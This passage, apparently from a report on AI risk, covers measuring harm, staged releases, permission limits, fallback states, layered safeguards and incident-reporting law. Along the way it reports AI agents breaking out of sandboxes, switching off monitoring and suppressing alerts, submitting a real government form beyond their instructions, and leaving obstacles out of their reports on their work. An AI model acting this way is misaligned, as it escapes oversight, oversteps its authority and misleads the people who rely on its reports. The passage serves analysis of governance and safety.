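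The arguments about wider damage are convincing, but they support counting that damage rather than multiplying deaths by a fixed factor. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued similarly in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that the number killed is a poor guide to an accident's impact on society, which depends heavily on what people take the accident to reveal about future danger. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can matter more than a large one whose causes are well understood. If a hospital failure would leave urgent patients with nowhere to go, an analyst can estimate the additional deaths and include them in N. The failure will then rank as worse on the tenfold line without special weighting. Uncertainty about very rare events and the risk of extinction are therefore the better reasons for a steeper line.

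### Exposure and control

Even a perfect measure of severity would not determine how strict the safeguards should be. A system that could kill 60 people needs stricter safeguards if it runs unattended all day than if it runs for an hour a year beside an operator with an off switch.

Carmakers deal with this through a standard called ISO 26262, which combines the severity of the injury a fault could cause with two other factors. Exposure, in the standard, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The result is a class from A to D, with D the most demanding. A potentially fatal fault belongs in class D if the dangerous situation arises on most drives and people can rarely avoid the harm. If the situation is extremely rare and drivers can nearly always cope, the same fatal fault needs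 only ordinary quality control. (Severity here means how badly a person is hurt, not how many people are.)

Barrett and colleagues applied the same three factors to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how rigorous such an argument had to be, which they call its criticality.

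Severity was high by definition, since the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure depended on whether DeepMind meant "internal deployment" to cover only its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and other products with billions of users. Controllability was doubtful, because scheming is covert and DeepMind had not described in detail who would supervise the model or how. The reviewers also noted that people can miss things when they are tired of alerts, short of time or too trusting of a machine.

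Severe harm can happen without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden anything, but the update had access to important systems and ordinary checks did not stop it.

The reviewers concluded that criticality was high and that DeepMind's evidence fell well short of what that level requires. In their view, tests of a model's behaviour cannot alone justify a decision this critical. The verdict may be somewhat harsh, because they judged the safety case by the standards for a release without being able to establish whether DeepMind had relied on it when releasing the model or had published it as research. They also had little contact with the company and had to assume much about how its staff used the model. But the lack of those details is also their main complaint, because nobody outside DeepMind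 could judge exposure or controllability without them.

A developer can change both factors without changing the model. If DeepMind let only one team use Gemini 2.5 Pro, cut off its access to Google's products and required a person to approve every change it made to important software, a less demanding safety case might be enough. Conversely, the severity of a system whose faults kill one person at a time is low compared with any of the catastrophic thresholds, but with hundreds of millions of users and nobody watching most of the conversations, it may need safeguards as strict as those for a system that could kill 60 people in a night.

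## Safeguards that limit the harm

A developer or operator can limit the harm from breaches by lowering any term in the formula H = N × r × q × s. Training and testing lower r, the chance of a breach. Narrow permissions lower q and s because they leave fewer ways for a breach to hurt anyone. Releasing a new version slowly and withdrawing it quickly lower N, the number of uses that a fault can reach.

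| What the safeguard reduces | Examples | A common way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | Training; tests; a simple program that blocks forbidden acts | A situation arises that nobody tested or wrote a rule for |
| Number of people exposed | Staged release; access only for approved users | The fault is too rare to show up in a small group |
| Authority | Narrow permissions; caps on speed; limits on place | People widen the limits for convenience, or the system gets round them |
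| Time until someone stops it | Supervision; an emergency stop | Nobody notices in time, or stopping does harm of its own |

### Making breaches rarer

Better training reduces breaches. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But the flags cover only the misconduct the detector caught.

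Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that training and testing can be enough for a system on which lives depend. Engineers of such systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing cannot confirm a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for an AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with "guards", simpler programs that check its behaviour and can override it.

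Even a very crude safeguard can work. The San Francisco hospital whose staff gave a boy 38½ antibiotic tablets could have stopped the order with a fixed maximum dose that no doctor or pharmacist could override. Such a safeguard needs only a table of doses, so it is easy to test, and it works the same way whether a tired doctor or a chatbot placed the order.

A guard for a car is much harder to build. It has to detect other road users, which usually requires AI, so it may miss the same pedestrian as the system it is checking. Guards also do little about failures in which every component meets its specification but the combination is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby put the 737 MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike outage in that class, and Waymo's school-bus defect looks like another example.

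### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if no fault appears. Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times a day, and a new version harms one person in every 100,000 uses. The developer withdraws the version after five reports of harm, and reporting and withdrawal together take three days.

If everyone gets the new version at once, it harms 100 people a day. It harms the fifth person after a little over an hour and another 300 during the three days, about 305 in total. If only 1% of uses go to the new version, it harms one person a day. It then harms the fifth person after five days and three more during the three days that follow, about eight in total.

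Both results assume that somebody reports every harm. More generally,

people harmed ≈ k/p + h × d

where k is the number of reports that triggers the withdrawal, p is the share of harms that people report, h is the number harmed per day and d is the delay in days. Staging the release lowers h and leaves k/p unchanged.

| Situation | Full release | 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm reported | 305 harmed in 3 days | 8 harmed in 8 days |
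| One harm in ten reported | 350 harmed in 3½ days | 53 harmed in 53 days |
| Fault 100 times rarer, every harm reported | 8 harmed in 8 days | 5 harmed in 503 days |

Staging seems to help even when people report only one harm in ten, but this assumes that the developer keeps the version at 1% of users for 53 days, which hardly any developer would do. If the developer widens access after two weeks, it will have received one or two reports on average, and the chance that it has received five is about 1 in 70. The version then almost certainly goes to everyone, and it harms about 350 people before the developer withdraws it, the same number as without staging.

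A rare fault is even more likely to go undetected. The fault that harms one in 10 million uses has an 87% chance of causing no harm during two weeks at 1%. By the rule of three, those 1.4 million harmless uses rule out only rates above about two in a million. A fault at that rate would harm about 20 people a day at full release.

Under-reporting is a problem for developers that want to count harms. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened while its driver-assistance software was on. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. The same document shows that Tesla took seven months to report a fatal crash, from 28 November 2023 to 27 June 2024. With a delay that long in the chatbot example, even the 1% release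 would harm more than 200 people.

If the harm could be a death, the developer might withdraw the version after a single report. That would reduce the expected number harmed at 1% from eight to four, but it would produce many false alarms, because some users of any popular chatbot die for unrelated reasons. Comparing the 1% with similar users who still have the old version would help to show whether the new version is causing deaths, though with so few deaths this may take months.

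A quick withdrawal can limit harm almost as much as a staged release. If the developer withdrew the version within an hour of the fifth harm, a full release would harm about nine people instead of 305.

The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations. This makes sense because OpenAI is worried about the model's hacking skills and can check who the organisations are. But their staff's use of the model is unlikely to show how it answers a lonely 16-year-old late at night.

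### Smaller permissions, slower actions, fewer places

An agent that books hospital scans needs permission to read doctors' urgent marks and fill empty appointments, but not to delete a mark or cancel another patient's scan. If the hospital withholds those last two permissions, the agent can still book an urgent patient too late, but it can't erase her urgent mark, so a clerk has a chance to catch the mistake.

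Permissions tend to grow because staff get tired of approving requests and grant wider access to save time. Harmless permissions can also become dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read patients' files and send email can leak the files, although neither permission alone would make that possible.

Capping how fast an agent can act limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. If the booking agent may change only 20 appointments an hour, a fault that runs overnight for ten hours affects at most 200 patients. Without the cap, it could affect the whole waiting list within minutes. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent together, since 50 copies with separate caps of 20 could still make 1,000 changes an hour. The same cap would do harm after a train crash, when a hospital needs to rebook hundreds of patients at once, so somebody on duty must be able to raise it.

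A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers built it for. A driverless taxi's domain might be certain streets of one city in dry weather. This limit holds only if the system can detect when it has left the domain. Checking its location against a street map is easy, but detecting fog or glare is hard.

Developers also restrict who may use a system. Futurum Group reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit the versions of their models with the strongest hacking abilities to approved users. This reduces misuse but does little about breaches by the model itself. A model that nobody outside OpenAI could use produced most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says an Anthropic spokesperson made the same general point, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

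Since that attack, OpenAI has restricted what its research models can reach. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the environments where it trains its leading models will no longer have access to the live internet, and several further barriers separate them from other systems. But these barriers are software, and a capable agent may find a flaw in them.

### Stopping, and somewhere safe to stop

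Stopping a system helps only if it has a good fallback state, the safest condition it can enter when it cannot continue normally. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which stops and waits until its operator can take it out of service. Even this safe failure delays the passengers.

Halting is a worse fallback for a car. A car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may be hit, and one that pulls over has to keep driving with the fault that triggered the fallback. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision, so the taxi then pulled over as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after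 most crashes, but here it would have been safer to stay still. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after more kinds of collision.

A hospital service has to continue while engineers repair its software. Suppose the booking software handles 10,000 urgent patients a day across a region and wrongly delays ten of them by six weeks, a total of 420 patient-days. Switching it off for a day with nothing to replace it would delay all 10,000 by a day, a total of 10,000 patient-days. We can't decide whether to switch it off from these totals alone, because a day's wait makes little difference to most patients with a slow-growing tumour but can kill someone with bleeding in the brain.

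The hospital can avoid the choice by going back to the previous version of the software or having staff book urgent patients by hand. Both need preparation, since somebody has to keep the old version ready and staff have to know how to book by hand. When the WannaCry malware locked computers in England's health service in May 2017, hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. No AI was involved, but a sudden shutdown of booking software would cause some of the same problems.

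Research models are easier to stop because nobody's treatment depends on them. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control that cuts off their further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. That is fast, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents. The 737 MAX also had a good fallback, grounding the planes, but the American regulator did not order it until after the second crash.

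### When a person has to step in

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is investigating two ways this supervision may fail.

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, after reports that cars using Full Self Driving (FSD) had broken traffic laws. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that about 2.88 million cars have FSD and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the incidents come from drivers' complaints, so they are allegations, and no rate can be calculated from them without the miles driven.

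The reports mostly describe cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six cases, a car entered an intersection against a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured someone. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red, much as the Waymos did beside school buses. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but it may remain at other intersections.

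Since the driver is responsible, Tesla could blame each of these incidents on the driver's failure to intervene. NHTSA is mainly asking whether some of the software's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they leave the driver no real chance to prevent them.

A rough calculation shows how small that chance can be. A car approaching a red light at 40 mph has to start braking about 175 feet from the line to stop comfortably, or about 75 feet from it if it brakes hard. If the software fails to brake, the driver sees nothing unusual until the 175-foot point. The driver then has 1.7 seconds before the 75-foot point to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't merely braking late, and press the pedal. American road designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice and respond to a hazard, and a driver who took that long would stop nearly 50 feet past the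 line, in the middle of the intersection. An alert driver with a foot over the brake might need only a second, but staying that ready at every light takes about as much effort as driving without the software.

A swerve into oncoming traffic can leave even less time, because nothing in the car's earlier behaviour suggests it is coming. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. A warning helps only if it comes early enough for the driver to notice it, decide what to do and act, and for the car to respond.

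NHTSA opened the other investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 to examine crashes in poor visibility, such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla's software relies entirely on cameras and includes a feature that should detect when visibility is too poor for them to work well. In these crashes, the software either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. The agency found nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, but by Tesla's own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine.

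On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded PE24031 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage of investigation. In September, Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* reported that the analysis covered 3.2 million cars and was the last step before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation of traffic violations has moved more slowly. A year after that investigation opened, UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) listed it among the agency's actions on Tesla but did not report an upgrade or a closure.

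Even an early warning may not help a driver who is asleep. Soha recounts an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of people apparently sleeping in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, complained that a message about drowsiness in some cars could encourage tired drivers to turn on FSD. The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they are consistent with the Tempe crash, in which the test car's operator had stopped watching a machine that usually worked.

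Giving the person more control isn't always safer either. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the software as FSD and adds that NHTSA is also investigating. Drivers need to be able to override the software to correct it, but this also allows them to cause a crash. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals had a similar power.

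### Several layers of protection

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so engineers use several. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and they fail independently, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three.

If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and half of each check's misses have the same cause, that cause alone defeats all three checks for 1 in 20 faults. The other misses add almost nothing because they rarely coincide. The three checks together therefore miss about 50 times as many faults as the 1 in 1,000 they would miss if their failures were unrelated. Even ten checks with this weakness would still miss about 1 in 20. Adding a single check that also misses one fault in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the total to about 1 in 200.

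Glare could be such a common cause in a Tesla. It blinds the cameras used to detect the car ahead, may prevent the software from recognising that they are blinded, and dazzles the driver. The sun would not affect a radar, but Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far the same problem affects alignment techniques, which developers use or propose to make AI systems behave as intended. They assess seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

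Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate the model's replies and training favours the replies they prefer. Another replaces most of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
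- The model pretends to share its developers' aims during training.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson for new situations.

Using all three together may therefore add much less protection than their number suggests.

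Other techniques have different weaknesses. In "debate", two AI systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but the two systems might collude. "Representation engineering" finds and alters patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. Using both techniques would cover most of the seven conditions, but both could still fail if the model learned the wrong lesson from its training, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

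The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses also put developers at the greatest disadvantage. One of them, "Scientist AI", is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act in the world. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to adopt it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might adopt it instead.

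The paper describes its analysis as exploratory. The analysis is theoretical and sorts each combination only into yes, no or unclear, so nobody can use it to calculate how often several techniques would fail together. Another researcher might sort some combinations differently. The paper also leaves out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring, which are the most likely to fail for different reasons from the techniques it covers.

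OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining alignment training with sealed-off environments, safeguards that block certain acts, and monitoring. This is a better mix than several kinds of training alone. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had not verified the company's repairs.

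### Delay as a safeguard

A developer can also delay a system's release, or stop training it, until its safeguards have caught up. OpenAI did both in 2026.

In August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to such a step for this reason. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its control, but it withdrew the promise in February. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research environments (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Many other Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI could move them to stricter environments, and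 it gave priority to safety research. By September, OpenAI believed its safeguards were sufficient for release, according to its *path to astra*.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed.

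One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. The correction had therefore protected almost nobody, and the pause helped people far outside OpenAI.

During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was also dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users what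 it had done.

The delay applied only to that model. By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also reaches "Critical", the higher of the two levels of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra has the protections OpenAI built for Astra. The safety policy calls for OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is a weaker requirement than having them in place.

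OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with the older GPT-6, so the new model may still be better than GPT-6.1, but seven weeks do not seem to have been enough to solve the problem.

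How much a delay achieves depends on what the developer does with the time. If a new chatbot would cause one death a week, holding it back for eight weeks would prevent eight deaths. If the developer also used that time to halve the risk, the change would prevent another 52 deaths in the first two years after release. If the developer changed nothing about the model, the delay would prevent only the eight deaths, and it would also postpone whatever good the model would have done.

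In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model, although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The company has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The evaluators' reports could help outsiders judge whether OpenAI resumes training because it has solved a problem or because waiting has become too expensive.

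The pressure to resume is considerable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Some insiders want to keep future models inside the companies or stop training them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that neither company has announced a general halt, and OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 the day before the article appeared.

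OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other companies apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared limits so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

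## Reporting, correction and compensation after a breach

When a safeguard fails, people can still prevent some of the harm. Suppose the booking software at the 1,000 hospitals starts to ignore urgent marks, and each hospital scans one urgent patient too late every week. A clerk at one hospital notices. If the hospital tells its patients, some can have the scan before their illness becomes untreatable. If it also tells the supplier and an authority, the other 999 hospitals can start checking the marks by hand. A correction then ends the delays, and an investigation shows whether the correction dealt with every cause. Compensation pays for the treatment patients now need, and the prospect of paying it gives the supplier a reason to test the next version more carefully.

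### Detection and notice

Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had given a false tip about a murder, and another nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

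Most legal deadlines for reporting start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its systems badly has less to report. Anthropic's notice would have met a 15-day deadline, because only the last nine days would have counted. Agents can also hide incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own report in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

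Notifying the people affected by a breach lets them protect themselves. An organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and look for altered files. The Insider reports that Anthropic notified all the agencies whose websites its models had misused. OpenAI told CBS News that it had notified affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Individuals are harder to reach, and the reporting laws described below require reports to officials rather than to the injured person.

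Sometimes the warning would have to be about a user. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the allegation is true, a warning might have saved lives, provided the police acted on it. But if a company reported every alarming conversation, most of the people it reported would never have hurt anyone, and some users in distress would stop confiding in the chatbot or anyone else.

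### Who has to report, and how soon

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline after a death | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority | A serious incident | 10 days | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 10 days under a voluntary code | Since August 2025 |
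| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU's first duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a public benefit or a job interview. The provider, usually the developer, normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and within ten days at the latest. If the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later.

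The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules in 2026, just before they were due to apply on 2 August. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The article on incident reporting is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the rules that identify those systems apply. Some deaths must be reported anyway under other rules, such as those for medical devices, which cover software sold as a device and also set a ten-day deadline for reporting a death.

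The Omnibus kept the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but developers that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm to someone's health within 15.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline is 72 hours. In the hospital example, where 1,000 urgent patients a week are scanned too late, about 2,100 would be affected in 15 days and about 430 in 72 hours, assuming the authority then warns the other hospitals at once. A report written within three days will often be wrong about the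 cause, but hospitals can check urgent marks by hand before anyone knows why the software ignores them.

#### Deaths that fall outside the definitions

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape supervision in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged would probably fit none of them. The EU's wider definition includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death, so the developer might have to report the suicide there under the duty for general-purpose models. A separate US federal order requires companies to report fatal crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA within five days.

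It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. The loss-of-control category does not apply because the attack injured nobody. The deception category might apply, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test counts as one.

Defining which incidents must be reported can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for leaving key terms unclear, and compares its term "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

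*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a case, before release, for why their system does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment and then investigate. This definition would cover many events that injure nobody. But it would also reward vagueness, because fewer events would count as incidents if a developer claimed less.

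Congress has not settled on a national rule, though members have proposed bills. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve the tracking of AI incidents. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers of the most advanced models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

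### The White House's instruction of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. President Trump had announced the task force five days earlier and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Trump has told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't describe the systems' abilities.

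The task force was responding to the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department. As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that.

The instruction is best understood as a demand from powerful officials, without any known legal force of its own, although it sounds binding. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relies on Axios by way of Anadolu Agency. But the account mentions no penalty or means of checking compliance. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", yet they did not discuss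 any new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two days later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports.

Companies still have reasons to obey the instruction. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has been investigating several AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The FTC has legal powers regardless of the instruction's status.

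On 16 October three federal agencies published more detailed practices, which are openly voluntary, for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. In Hoefer's summary of their main definition, a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies exclude cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. They also want companies to share control near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. Unlike near misses on the roads, these need not have put anyone at risk of injury.

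In mid-November Emil Michael, the defence official responsible for the reporting system, was still working on national standards. At the end of the month, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

### Correcting the fault and finding out why

A quick repair can destroy the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt an overloaded service in July, it wiped an early version of the message board its agents were using to communicate. The EU's AI Act will forbid providers to alter a system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. For the booking software, it would be reasonable to save a copy of the faulty version and its records, then install the correction the same day. Under the American agencies' practices, companies should similarly keep tamper-proof records, reconstruct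 what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before the system runs again.

Someone also has to check the repair, because a correction can reach every copy and still miss some of the causes, as Waymo's recall suggests. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance.

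A good investigation is risky for the company that carries it out. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details could help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports short and vague.

American aviation separates learning from punishment. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional mistakes that they report within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The NTSB's final accident reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, although victims' lawyers can prove the same facts by other means. Neither rule stops injured people from claiming compensation.

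The Trump administration seems to be considering something similar, but news reports disagree about whom it would protect. At its meeting on 12 November, the White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, describes this as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed, and CNA mentions protection for operators of critical infrastructure. The case for protecting a hospital that reports being hacked is strong, but protecting the developer whose agents hacked it is much harder to justify, unless the protection covers only fines for incidents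 that the developer reports promptly.

### California's case against OpenAI

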